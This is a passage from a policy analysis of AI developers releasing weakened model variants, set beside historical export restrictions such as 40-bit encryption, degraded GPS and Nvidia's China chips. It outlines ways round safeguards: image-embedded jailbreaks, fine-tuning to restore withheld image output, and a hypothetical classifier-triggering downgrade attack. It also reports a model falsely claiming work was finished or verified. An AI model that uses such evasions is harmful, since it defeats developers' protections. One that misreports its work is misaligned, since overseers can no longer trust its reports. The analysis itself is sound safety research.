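Anthropic introduced the restriction because it was worried about speeding up less careful developers, though it was uncertain how serious this risk was. Its terms already prohibited using Claude to develop competing models, and a technical safeguard would also stop people who ignored the terms. Anthropic hid the safeguard because users can probe a visible one, so a visible one has to be robust, which takes time. In a statement reproduced by Willison, the company said an invisible safeguard could be narrower and ready sooner, with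 very few false positives.

A visible block shows an attacker which wording failed, so they can try another. But this is equally true in biology and cybersecurity, where Anthropic built visible safeguards anyway. The company's explanation suggests that secrecy was mainly a way to launch sooner.

Anthropic reversed the decision the day after launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". It said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8 and the API would return a reason for each refusal. It also warned that users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers. The restriction remained, though Willison thought it would be much better to drop it.

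Jeremy Howard, co-founder of the research group fast.ai, objected that Anthropic was limiting other developers while still using its best model for its own frontier research, so AI would keep advancing and power would become more concentrated. According to Fortune (2026), he proposed that the leading company agree not to use its top model for frontier AI research, while everyone else would have access to it. He said the frontier would then stop advancing "by definition". That doesn't follow, because a rival could use the model to build a better one and take the lead. His criticism of Anthropic's internal use is stronger, since no safeguard on Fable 5 limits what Anthropic does with the full model.

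Making the fallback visible also helped outside testers, who can exclude an answer from their results if they know a weaker model wrote it. Even so, *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some test questions or sent them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic would keep the data for 30 days.

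## Withholding modalities, model sizes or features at launch

A developer can leave a dangerous feature out of a product, which avoids the errors a classifier would make in screening requests. It can withhold a modality (a kind of input or output, such as images or sound), the largest size of a model, or a tool that connects the model to other software. The model may still have the ability, but customers cannot use it.

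Withholding a feature helps most when the feature is itself the danger. A fraudster who wants to impersonate someone's daughter on the phone needs voice cloning, so a speech product without it is useless for that fraud. Removing image uploads does less to stop someone making a chemical weapon, who mainly wants the model's knowledge of chemistry and can type a description of his apparatus instead.

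### GPT-2's four sizes

OpenAI announced GPT-2 in February 2019 and released only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million weights. In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), the company worried that people would use the largest version to write misleading news, impersonate others and mass-produce abuse or spam. It admitted that other researchers could reproduce the model, but hoped to limit how many did so at first and to give the field time to discuss the consequences.

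OpenAI decided only later to release the larger versions one by one. MIT Technology Review reports that the company revised its position in May and called the new plan a "staged release". OpenAI published the version with 355 million weights that month, the one with 774 million in August, and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

OpenAI used the time between releases for research. It gave four outside institutions access to the larger versions, and a team at Cornell University asked people to rate how credible GPT-2's text was. The average rating was 6.07 out of 10 for the 355-million-parameter version, 6.72 for the 774-million-parameter version and 6.91 for the full model. OpenAI said the small increase between the last two made it more inclined to release the full model.

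Comparing each version only with the one before it lets risk build up through small increases. The increase from the May version to the full model was 0.84, more than four times the final step. Averages also understate the gain for a selective user, such as a propagandist who generates 25 articles and publishes only the best one. OpenAI's report on the process, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), noted that the full model's advantage over the 774-million-parameter version lay mainly in its best outputs.

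OpenAI also watched websites and forums with a history of disinformation. It found people discussing misuse, but no sign that they were writing code to carry it out, and the discussion had declined by mid-May. It could not observe governments or sophisticated criminals in this way. These results do not show that withholding the full model prevented any harm, because OpenAI saw no clear misuse of the smaller versions that anyone could download.

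By August, OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and Nvidia had trained a model with 8.3 billion weights. None had yet published a model the size of the full GPT-2. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, intended to publish his copy but changed his mind after talking to researchers. Two master's students at Brown University published theirs before OpenAI's November release. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues estimated in *OpenGPT-2* that training their version cost about $50,000 in rented computing. The students had no previous experience of language modelling, and they argued that secrecy offered little protection because so many others could do the same.

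They also argued that defenders needed large models to detect machine-written text. OpenAI had already met part of that need in May by publishing, for each of the four versions, about 250,000 samples per generation method. Researchers could therefore train detectors on the full model's writing without having the model, a useful compromise when the withheld model produces text. OpenAI's best detector identified the full model's writing about 95% of the time, which the company thought too low to rely on alone.

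The staged release delayed access to the full model by at most nine months, and by less for anyone with $50,000 and some skill. The Decoder reports that Chip Huyen, an engineer then at Nvidia, doubted the staged release had been particularly useful, because the work was so easy to replicate, but thought it might set a precedent. The cost of copying a model also keeps falling. According to Willison (2024), by May 2024 a programmer could train the smallest GPT-2 from scratch in 90 minutes for $20.

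### Images and faces in GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in 2022 and launched it in March 2023, but did not make image input broadly available until September. In the meantime it tested the feature with Be My Eyes, a company that makes tools for blind people, and with more than a thousand other early users. By September, 16,000 blind and low-vision testers were requesting an average of 25,000 image descriptions a day.

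The delay gave OpenAI time to deal with a new kind of jailbreak. An attacker could put forbidden instructions in a picture of text, which a filter that searches typed words would miss. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), further training and a separate refusal system together met the company's target of refusing every prohibited request in a test set of screenshots.

After the launch, OpenAI still withheld the model's ability to name people from their faces. The model could do this for some public figures. The Decoder reports that it recognised OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, but not people with few pictures online. OpenAI withheld the feature by training the model to refuse such requests, and it refused more than 98% of them in internal tests.

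During testing, OpenAI had used a cruder method, blurring faces before the model processed the picture. Microsoft did the same in its Bing chatbot, which ran on OpenAI's technology, according to ID Tech Wire's *OpenAI Restricts GPT-4’s Facial Recognition Capabilities*. Blurring also prevented the model from describing a stranger's smile or a relative's appearance. Be My Eyes' *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023) called the result "frustrating and disappointing" for blind users, who wanted descriptions rather than names. OpenAI then began designing safeguards that would let the service describe faces without identifying anyone.

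Someone who wanted to identify a stranger lost much less, because Clearview AI and PimEyes, two face-search services, were already far better at it than GPT-4. The restriction kept OpenAI from adding another such tool, but it could do little to prevent face searches in general.

OpenAI judged that image input did not meaningfully change GPT-4's weapons-related capabilities, so it reused its earlier assessment of the text-only model. That was plausible in 2023, when the model misidentified drugs such as fentanyl from drawings of their chemical structure. The assumption is less safe for models that beat experts at working out why a virology experiment failed, since a photograph of the experiment might show details that a beginner wouldn't know to mention.

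### Voice cloning

In late 2022, OpenAI developed Voice Engine, a model that can imitate a speaker from a 15-second recording. It used the model for ChatGPT's spoken answers from September 2023, and in November it offered developers six preset voices based on samples from professional actors, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on how Voice Engine works and our safety research* (2024). The model could copy other voices, but customers could not give it a recording.

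In March 2024 OpenAI let a small group of partners try Voice Engine's voice cloning feature but declined to release it widely, citing the risk of impersonation in an election year. Fortune (2024) reported that authorities in New Hampshire were investigating automated calls to thousands of voters in a voice that imitated President Joe Biden. Several startups already sold voice cloning, and the people behind the calls had almost certainly used something other than Voice Engine, since its cloning was not on sale.

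OpenAI also hoped the preview would persuade banks to stop using customers' voices as proof of identity. That would help against every voice-cloning tool, so it may be more useful than keeping one tool off the market.

OpenAI later sold the feature as Custom Voices, with restrictions. *Updates for developers building with voice* (Salama, 2025) announced broader access in December 2025, 21 months after the preview, but only for eligible customers, "to ensure safe use". By October 2026 OpenAI also let all API customers create a voice from a written description, such as a calm adult with a mid-range pitch, but did not allow them to request an imitation of a named person. A company can therefore have a distinctive voice for its telephone service without being given the means to copy anyone's voice.

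Customers who want to copy a real voice still need OpenAI's approval. They must also supply a second recording of the speaker reading a set consent sentence, and the voices in the two recordings must match. A fraudster with only a clip from someone's social media account would not have the consent recording. He could try to fake it with another company's cloning tool, but he would then have little need for OpenAI's. In 2026, for example, xAI offered voice cloning from a clip of up to two minutes.

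### What Meta left out of its open-weight releases

In July 2023 Meta published the weights of its Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights. It also trained a version with 34 billion but delayed its release. According to a footnote in *Llama 2* (2023), Meta didn't have time for enough red teaming, which means testing a model by attacking it.

Meta delayed this model size because its testing was incomplete, not because the model had reached a dangerous level of ability. The delay did little to limit what attackers could do, since anyone could download the larger 70-billion-parameter version. It may still have been sensible, because a model can have faults that its larger and smaller versions lack, and nobody can recall published weights.

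In June 2024, Meta released versions of Chameleon that accepted text and images but produced only text. Chameleon converts images into tokens and predicts them the same way it predicts words, so one model can produce both. Meta said it recognised that risks remained and was not releasing the image generation model.

Outsiders restored image output the following month. At each step, a model of this kind gives token i the probability

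p(i) = exp(wᵢ · h) / Σⱼ exp(wⱼ · h),

where h is the list of numbers from the last layer and wᵢ is the set of weights that scores token i. Chern, Su and colleagues (2024), in *ANOLE*, adjusted only the wᵢ for image tokens and left the rest of the model alone. That was fewer than 40 million weights out of 7 billion, or under 0.6%. They used 5,859 pictures and about half an hour on eight high-end chips.

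Chern and colleagues needed only about four chip-hours to restore Chameleon's image generation. The model's pretraining had included images, so it had already learned most of what it needed to produce them. O'Brien and colleagues' attack on their filtered models used about 34 chip-hours and restored only part of the missing biology knowledge. Blocking an output after training therefore offers almost no protection once the weights are public.

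Withholding the feature may have made the public version less safe. Meta had trained its released models for safety, but Chern and colleagues warned that they had not done the same for the images their version produced. Chern and several of the same colleagues later built on that version in *Thinking with Generated Images* (2025). By then, GPT-4o and Google's Gemini could also produce text and pictures together, and separate image generators were public before Chameleon existed.

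### When withholding works

Withholding a feature should reduce harm most when the harm depends on that feature, few others supply it, and the developer controls the servers. The table applies these conditions to the five cases.

| What the developer withheld | Did the harm depend on it? | Were substitutes scarce? | Did the developer keep control of it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2's larger sizes | Partly; smaller sizes also wrote credible text | For some months | Yes, until it published them |
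| Face identification in GPT-4 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Voice Engine's cloning | Yes | No | Yes |
| Llama 2's 34-billion size | No; a larger size was available | No | Yes |
| Chameleon's image output | Yes | No | No |

None of the cases met all three conditions, so they cannot show how well withholding works when all three are met, but they do show why substitutes matter. Suppose 1,000 fraudsters would have used OpenAI's voice cloning, and 900 of them use another service instead. Withholding it has then stopped 100. OpenAI can truthfully claim that its product gives outsiders no more than they could already get, which is close to premise 2 of the release argument, even though the amount of fraud has hardly changed.

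Users have the fewest substitutes for the newest abilities, but the abilities that push a model over a threshold are rarely separate features. OpenAI reserved GPT-6 Astra's most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*. It had to rely on refusals and classifiers because hacking uses the same text and software tools as ordinary programming. Size doesn't cleanly separate models by ability either, since GPT-6.1 Sol nearly matched the larger GPT-6 Astra on some tests.

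A company can also suddenly lose control of a hosted model if its weights leak. In 2022 Stability AI at first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion only through a hosted service, planning to publish the weights later. Somebody leaked them after 12 days, according to *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023). The same survey estimates that substantial research on a model's social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. A company that plans to study a model between release stages therefore has to protect the weights for at least that long.

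### Safety, publicity or product timing

Critics have suspected other motives since GPT-2. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) described a largely negative reaction among academic language researchers, including the charge that OpenAI had withheld the model to get media attention. EFF, a digital rights group, took no position on whether OpenAI should have withheld the model, but thought the company's release strategy could have been much better and objected to hinting at dangers without backing them up.

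Evidence that outsiders can check makes the publicity explanation less likely. In February 2019, OpenAI's case rested largely on hand-picked samples and hypothetical harms. When Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview in 2026, it could point to specific software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The software's maintainers can confirm whether such flaws are real. A company can still benefit from the publicity, though, and a real danger probably attracts more of it.

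A developer that cared only about attention or sales would have little reason to keep a feature restricted once its rivals were profiting from it. OpenAI continued to limit voice cloning while VentureBeat described the market as "heating up", with competitors such as ElevenLabs. That is some evidence of real caution, though fear of lawsuits could also explain it.

Product timing is harder to rule out as a reason for a delay. If safety determines the date, the developer should be able to name a test the feature failed, the changes it made in response, and the later result that allowed the release. OpenAI came fairly close to this with image input, publishing results from before and after its work on screenshot jailbreaks. With GPT-2, it said in August 2019 that a partner's findings or misuse of the 774-million-parameter version could change its plans, but it did not specify what finding would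 be enough. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute then showed that people could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda for four extremist ideologies, and OpenAI released the full model in November anyway. Larger models were already available by then, so the decision was reasonable. But OpenAI also said it was keeping to its plan in order to provide a complete test case of staged release.

Outsiders could tell whether safety caused a delay in more of these cases if they had internal records as well as public statements. Safety was probably the cause if a feature was ready in March, failed a safety test in April and went on sale after passing in August, but probably not if engineers only finished it in August. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access, partly because auditors may fear losing access if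 they publish unflattering results. If such a board could also see the test dates, it could check a company's explanation for a delay.

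## Deliberately weakened export versions of other technologies

Governments were releasing weakened versions of technologies abroad long before OpenAI withheld GPT-2. The United States and the Soviet Union let foreigners have weaker encryption, navigation signals, computer chips and fighter aircraft, and kept the full versions for themselves or their closest allies. Most of these cases are old enough to show whether the restrictions worked, while most AI cases are still too recent. The restrictions usually worked for a few years at best, either because they didn't limit what made the product dangerous or because buyers got the missing capability elsewhere.

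### Export-grade encryption

Encryption scrambles a message using a key, a number that an eavesdropper doesn't know. In the 1990s the US government tried to keep strong encryption from foreigners, so American companies made a weaker "export-grade" version of their software. The usual limit for the cipher that scrambles the traffic was a 40-bit key. An eavesdropper can break such a cipher by trying every possible key, of which there are

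2⁴⁰ = 1,099,511,627,776.

A computer that tries a million keys a second can find a 40-bit export key in at most 12.7 days, and in about half that on average. At a billion keys a second, it needs at most 18 minutes. American customers could get 128-bit keys, and trying all of those at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

According to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), officials considered some export ciphers strong enough for everyday use, yet the US government could still break them. Others could soon break them too. In 1995, Damien Doligez, a researcher in France, used idle computers to break a 40-bit session from the Netscape web browser in about eight days.

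Foreign users also had ways around the limit. Netscape's export browser could switch to 128-bit keys when it connected to an approved bank, so it contained the code for strong encryption. Farrell McKay, an Australian programmer, gave away a patch called Fortify that turned on strong encryption for every site. Customers could also buy from suppliers outside the United States. In 1999, researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries.

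The US government relaxed the rules in 2000, but many websites kept the weak modes so that old browsers could still connect. According to Cryptography Engineering's *Attack of the week* (2015), experts thought this was harmless because modern browsers would choose strong encryption anyway, and an attacker who got a weak connection would still have to break a 512-bit RSA key. RSA is a method that browsers and websites use to agree on a key. The website publishes a number that is the product of two secret primes, and anyone who can find the primes can read the traffic.

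*A Messy State of the Union* (Beurdouche et al., 2015) revealed a flaw called FREAK that undermined this reasoning. An attacker between a browser and a website could change the browser's opening message to ask for export-grade encryption. Many browsers then accepted the weak key even though they had not requested it. Websites often reused one weak key for many visitors, so the attacker had to break it only once. Virus Bulletin reports that more than a third of sites with trusted certificates were vulnerable. They included the website of the National Security Agency, which the technology news site LWN blames for requiring the weak keys.

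Two months later, researchers announced Logjam, a related flaw in Diffie–Hellman, another way of agreeing on a key. Both sides know a large prime p and a number g. The browser chooses a secret a and sends gᵃ mod p (the remainder after dividing by p), and the website chooses a secret b and sends gᵇ mod p. Both can then calculate the same key, gᵃᵇ mod p. An eavesdropper has to work out a or b, which is extremely slow when p is large, but the export rules had limited p to 512 bits.

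Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2019), in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, describe the attack:

1. The attacker changes the browser's request for ordinary Diffie–Hellman to one for the export version.
2. The website replies with a 512-bit prime and signs its reply.
3. The attacker relabels the reply as ordinary Diffie–Hellman. The browser accepts it, because the signature doesn't cover the type of encryption.
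4. The attacker calculates b, then the key, and can read or alter everything that follows.

Most of the work in step 4 depends only on the prime, and 92% of the popular sites that supported the export version used one of two primes. Adrian and colleagues spent a week on preparatory calculations for each prime, after which they could break a connection in a median of 70 seconds. At that rate, breaking 10,000 connections that share a prime would take about 15 days including the preparation, or a little over two minutes each. The flaw affected 8.4% of the secure sites among the million most popular. Browser makers responded by rejecting short primes.

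A third flaw followed in March 2016. It affected 25% of popular sites, according to *The legacy of export-grade cryptography in the 21st century*, a talk by Nadia Heninger, who also worked on Logjam. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concluded that the export rules had weakened the design of web encryption so badly that they directly harmed people using modern software. Many of those people were Americans, whom the rules were never meant to restrict.

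### The civilian GPS signal

The US military built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and worried that adversaries would exploit its accuracy. On 25 March 1990, it began degrading the civilian signal, a practice called Selective Availability.

The military added small, unpredictable errors to the satellites' clock signals and altered the orbital data they sent. A clock error of 100 billionths of a second makes a satellite seem about 30 metres nearer or farther than it is, because radio waves travel that far in that time. According to the US government's *GPS and Selective Availability Talking Points*, this caused a horizontal error of around 100 metres, which varied in a way that kept users from quickly averaging it out. Authorised users had a code that removed the errors.

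Within months, the restriction hindered the military itself, because many American troops were using civilian receivers. The military set the errors to zero in September 1990 for the coming war with Iraq. It restored them the following July.

Civilian engineers got around the errors with differential GPS. A station at a precisely surveyed position compares the signals it receives with those it should be receiving, then broadcasts the difference. If a satellite seems 60 metres too far away at the station, it will seem about that much too far away on a nearby boat, and the boat's receiver can subtract the error. This gave positions accurate to between 1 and 7 metres. Ordinary GPS was accurate only to 10 or 20 metres even without the deliberate errors, whereas differential GPS also corrects natural errors, such as those from the upper atmosphere. The US Coast Guard ran correction stations for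 ships, so one part of the government was paying to remove errors that another part was adding.

Aviation Today's *The real reason selective availability was turned off* (2000) notes that Selective Availability, the deliberate degradation of civilian GPS signals, became increasingly irrelevant to surveyors and pilots who needed high precision. It still affected drivers and hikers with basic receivers, who were unlikely to use GPS for weapons. A government able to build a guided missile could probably also have set up a station to correct the errors.

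President Bill Clinton ended the practice at midnight on 1 May 2000. In *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals*, Clinton (2000) cited assessments that the change would have minimal impact on national security. The military had also shown that it could deny GPS signals to an enemy in a single region without making navigation worse elsewhere.

Clinton had promised to stop degrading the civilian GPS signal by 2006, and Aviation Today reports speculation that he acted early to discourage the European Union from building a rival system, Galileo. Europe built Galileo anyway. The military could still degrade the signal, and equipment makers complained in 2000 that they would still need software to handle the errors in case it did. In September 2007 the government decided to buy its next generation of satellites without the feature, according to its web page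 *Selective Availability*.

### Nvidia's chips for China

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow the modernisation of China's military. The rule covered a chip only if it reached both a processing limit and a data-transfer limit. The processing limit was a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800. TPP is a chip's trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it processes. Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 312 × 16 = 4,992. The data-transfer limit was 600 gigabytes per second for the chip's links to other chips.

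Nvidia could therefore avoid the rule by slowing the links, as it did with the A800 in 2022 and the H800 in 2023, both made for China. The table compares them with the standard chips and with two that Nvidia later sold in China.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 (standard) | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
| A800 (for China) | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2.0 TB/s |
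| H100 (standard) | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H800 (for China) | about 15,800 | 400 GB/s | 3.35 TB/s |
| H20 (for China) | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4.0 TB/s |
| H200 (standard) | about 15,800 | 900 GB/s | 4.8 TB/s |

Links matter because developers train a large model on thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. But programmers can have each chip keep calculating while it sends data. Suppose a training step on H100s takes 1 second of calculation and 0.2 seconds of communication. On H800s, communication would take 0.45 seconds, making the step about 21% slower, or hardly slower at all if calculation and communication overlap. DeepSeek, a skilled developer, used this kind of overlap to train its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in 2024, so the limit on links left it with most of what it needed.

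In October 2023, the US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped using link speed to decide which chips to restrict and added a limit on performance density, which is a chip's total processing performance (TPP) divided by its area, according to BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors*. Hughes Hubbard's *U.S. Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security Rule* explains that the density limit was meant to stop buyers from getting around a per-chip limit by buying a larger number of smaller chips. Cutting a chip into four equal parts leaves each with a quarter of the TPP, but the density stays the same.

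Nvidia then designed the H20. Its TPP of 2,368 was just under a new limit of 2,400 and about 85% below the H100's. The lower TPP made the chip much worse for pretraining, but Nvidia restored the fast links and gave it more memory bandwidth than the H100.

Memory bandwidth matters most when a model is generating answers, because the chip has to read the weights from memory for each new token. If a model's weights take up 70 gigabytes, an H20 can read them about 57 times a second and an H100 about 48 times, so the weakened H20 could generate text slightly faster than the standard H100 for a single user. Higher bandwidth also helps with reinforcement learning, which needs huge numbers of practice answers.

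In April 2025 the US government began requiring a licence to export Nvidia's H20 chip and others with similar memory or link bandwidth. Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mostly for stock it could no longer sell. The government reversed this decision that summer, but by then Chinese buyers were less interested. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, had publicly said that the H20 was not even America's third-best chip, and Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying it.

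President Donald Trump then moved from weakened chips to older ones. In December 2025 he agreed to allow sales to China of the H200, a standard chip two generations behind Nvidia's best, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) reports that a company could export no more than half as many chips to China as it shipped to American customers, and that a third party in the United States had to test the chips.

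The US government approved nearly 900,000 AI chips from Nvidia and AMD for Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, but China let in relatively few. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. In November Nvidia said it had stopped shipping such chips to China, without saying why or for how long. BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) had recorded a warning that foreign products, including Chinese ones, would fill the gap left by American controls. By August 2026 James, in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, thought it was already too late for Nvidia because Chinese chips were taking over the market.

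Some customers got hold of better chips or used them remotely. Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* reports that US prosecutors charged three people in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to divert about $2.5 billion of American technology to China, including servers with Nvidia chips. Chinese companies could also legally rent computing power in countries such as Singapore.

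A US rule that took effect in November 2026 addresses such rentals. It requires a licence for advanced chips going to any data centre worldwide that supplies a China-based company with more than 12 million TPP in total, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is about 760 H200s or 5,070 H20s. Because the limit applies to the total, designing a weaker chip no longer gets around the controls. A Chinese company might still rent smaller amounts from several unconnected data centres, which would be more useful for running models than for training a large one.

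The latest disclosures raise doubts about how Washington set the conditions for the H200. Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026) reported on 4 December that Nvidia had passed the proposed conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance, which suggested changes. It isn't clear whether the Commerce Department accepted any of them.

### Export-model weapons

Viktor Suvorov, a Soviet intelligence officer who defected to Britain in 1978, popularised the term "monkey model" for a simplified Soviet weapon. In his 1982 book *Inside the Soviet Army*, he wrote that he had counted 63 simplifications in the version of the BMP-1 armoured vehicle intended for Arab customers. The Soviet Union did export simplified weapons, though the details of his account are hard to check.

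The MiG-23MS fighter, which the Soviet Union sold to several Arab countries in the 1970s, is a clearer example. It had the radar of the older MiG-21 and could not use the MiG-23's medium-range missiles, which could hit targets up to about 35 kilometres away. Its pilots had to get close enough to use short-range missiles.

Weakening the exported aircraft protected Soviet secrets as well as limiting the buyers. After Egypt fell out with Moscow, it gave some of its MiG-23s to the United States, whose air force flew them to learn how to fight against them. These aircraft lacked the better radar, so the Americans did not obtain it, and they risked underestimating the version that Soviet pilots flew. Outsiders who test only the reduced variant of an AI model might similarly underestimate the full model.

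Buyers were often unhappy with such aircraft. Iraq, which flew the MiG-23MS, ordered Mirage F1 fighters from France in 1977. The MiG's weaknesses were probably one reason, although Iraq also wanted to avoid depending on a single supplier.

The F-16/79 was a weakened version of the American F-16 fighter, designed for export. In 1977 President Jimmy Carter restricted sales of advanced weapons to avoid fuelling regional arms races, and in 1980 he approved the development of fighters for countries that were not allowed to buy America's most advanced ones. General Dynamics replaced the F-16's engine with the J79, a design from the 1950s. Maximum thrust fell from about 24,000 pounds to about 18,000, and the aircraft became heavier because the older engine needed a heat shield.

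No air force flew the F-16/79. President Ronald Reagan loosened Carter's policy in 1981 and agreed to sell standard F-16s to Pakistan, after which other countries had little reason to accept a weaker version. Singapore first chose the F-16/79 but then switched to the standard engine. Northrop spent more than $1 billion of its own money on a competing export fighter, the F-20, and did not sell any.

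### What the precedents imply for reduced variants

A precise limit can still leave a dangerous capability intact. Nvidia's A800 and H800 chips met the export rule exactly but kept nearly all the computing power needed to train a model. Likewise, leaving hacking practice out of Opus 5's training may have done little to limit attacks on weakly secured company networks. A developer should therefore identify the harm it wants to prevent and the abilities an attacker would need to cause it, then check that the weakened model lacks at least one of those abilities.

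The workarounds for encryption and GPS undermined the restrictions because many people could use one person's solution. McKay wrote Fortify once, and any Netscape user could install it. A single GPS station could correct every receiver within range. Many people can likewise use a published jailbreak, or an open-weight model that somebody has retrained and uploaded again. A reduction that the average user can't undo therefore offers little protection if the most skilled user can undo it and is willing to share the result.

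Rules that allow a weak version should also include a plan for removing it. Web servers kept export ciphers for 15 years after most companies had stopped needing them, which let attackers force strong connections down to the weak setting. The fallback in Fable 5 might allow a comparable attack. An attacker could hide text in software to trigger the cyber classifier, so that Opus 4.8 reviews the code instead of the stronger Fable 5 and misses a flaw. No such attack is publicly known, but a developer could test for it, and the visible notice that a weaker model has answered would help users spot it.

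The effect on competitors is harder to predict. Jensen Huang argued, as Nvidia's chief executive, that keeping American chipmakers out of China could benefit their Chinese rivals, which is a reason to sell a weaker product instead of none. But China restricted even the relatively strong H200 because it wanted to depend less on American technology. A weakened AI model would push customers toward a less careful developer if it blocked too much of their ordinary work, so false positives are a safety problem as well as a commercial one.

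### Where the comparison fails

A developer cannot measure a model's hidden ability nearly as reliably as an engineer can measure a chip's link speed or anyone can calculate the number of 40-bit keys. The chip rules failed even with good measurements. A developer that releases a weakened model also has to choose the right quantity to limit, but with much less certainty that the limit has worked.

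Chips and aircraft are also physical objects, so officials can count the H200s in a Hong Kong warehouse, and smugglers have to move each one. Someone who steals a model's weights can copy them as often as they like, although they still need chips to run each copy. Export controls on hardware can therefore still work if some of it is smuggled, but a single leak of a full model's weights could defeat the purpose of releasing a weakened version. This difference matters for governments, which began applying export controls to AI models themselves in June 2026.

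Another difference favours AI developers. Anthropic can change Fable's classifiers on its own servers, whereas nobody could make millions of website operators switch off their export ciphers.

AI developers' customers are also more willing to accept a weakened product, because most of them never wanted the dangerous abilities. The F-16/79 found no market because air forces wanted the capabilities that General Dynamics had removed.

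## Measuring the variant's risk separately from the full model's

Anthropic had no figure for how much less dangerous Fable 5 was than Mythos 5, which has the same weights, whereas an engineer can measure exactly how much slower an H800's links are than an H100's. Premise 4 of the release argument requires tests that outsiders can trust, so somebody has to produce a figure for the reduction in danger, or a good substitute.

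A developer can estimate a variant's risk in three ways:

- It can test the variant as users meet it, with the refusals, classifiers and fallback all running.
- It can test the full model with the safeguards off, then argue separately that the safeguards will hold.
- It can point to a stronger model that it has already judged to be below the threshold, and infer that the new one is below it too. This inference is called an inherited bound.

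Anthropic used all three in 2026.

### Testing the product or the model underneath

Anthropic decided test by test whether to examine Fable 5 or Mythos 5. For everyday harms, it reported results for both. Fable 5 responded harmlessly to 96.94% of harmful requests sent through the API and Mythos 5 to 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The instructions Anthropic adds in its own app made a much larger difference. In long conversations about suicide and self-harm, Fable 5 responded appropriately 58% of the time through the API and 96% with those instructions.

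A test of the variant applies only to that product as it was on the test date. Anthropic describes its Fable 5 results as a snapshot from early June because it updates the instructions and classifiers on a different schedule from the models.

For cybersecurity, Anthropic reported Mythos 5's results with the safeguards off and published no scores for Fable 5. The classifiers had fired consistently in every cyber test, so Anthropic expected Fable 5 to score almost the same as Opus 4.8. It placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two cyber tiers, for models that still need human input to complete large operations, but added the classifiers anyway.

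The reasoning is sound for a user who openly asks for an attack. It doesn't cover a user who gets past the classifiers, and outsiders can't check the reasoning without the scores. Anthropic could have run the Firefox 147 exploit test on Fable 5 with the fallback on. If Fable 5 matched Opus 4.8, it would have produced about 22 working exploits in 250 attempts. A much higher number would have shown that some requests were getting past the classifiers.

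Testing the underlying model leaves gaps too. Anthropic used an earlier helpful-only version of Mythos 5 for its expert trials in biology. It expected that version to be about as dangerous as the final model, but did not compare the two directly.

### Inherited bounds

Let C be a model's ability in a dangerous field and T the threshold. If C(new) ≤ C(old) and C(old) < T, then C(new) < T. The developer only has to show that the new model is no more capable than the old one, which is usually much easier than measuring how far either is from the threshold.

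Anthropic used this argument for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 on its automated-research threshold, because Mythos Preview was more capable than both. Anthropic had to assess Mythos 5 directly because it had no stronger model to refer to. Mythos 5 scored 161.3 on the company's own index of general capability, compared with 158.9 for the best version of Mythos Preview.

This was hard because Mythos 5 had beaten the top human standard on all but one of the automated research tasks that Anthropic once used to rule out danger. The company relied mainly on its employees' experience with the model. In a sample of 886 everyday uses, Anthropic found 41 in which the model stated an unchecked guess as fact and 16 in which it wrongly reported work as finished or verified. This evidence gives good reason to doubt that Mythos 5 could replace a senior researcher, but it doesn't show how far below the threshold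 the model was.

An inherited bound also depends on ranking the models correctly. The 95% ranges for the two index scores overlap (157.3 to 165.4 for Mythos 5 and 156.2 to 162.8 for Mythos Preview), so the models' order is uncertain. A model with a higher overall score can also do worse on a particular task. Mythos Preview completed Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, in three of ten attempts, while Mythos 5 never did. With so few attempts, the difference may be luck. But if Mythos 5 had been tested first, a developer might have inferred from its failure that Mythos Preview would fail too.

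A model can also score low because it stops working too soon. In one research task, Opus 4.8 sped up a small model's training 33 times, while its predecessor, Opus 4.7, sped it up 51 times. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 typically stopped after one round of improvements, and that its best attempts came close to Opus 4.7's.

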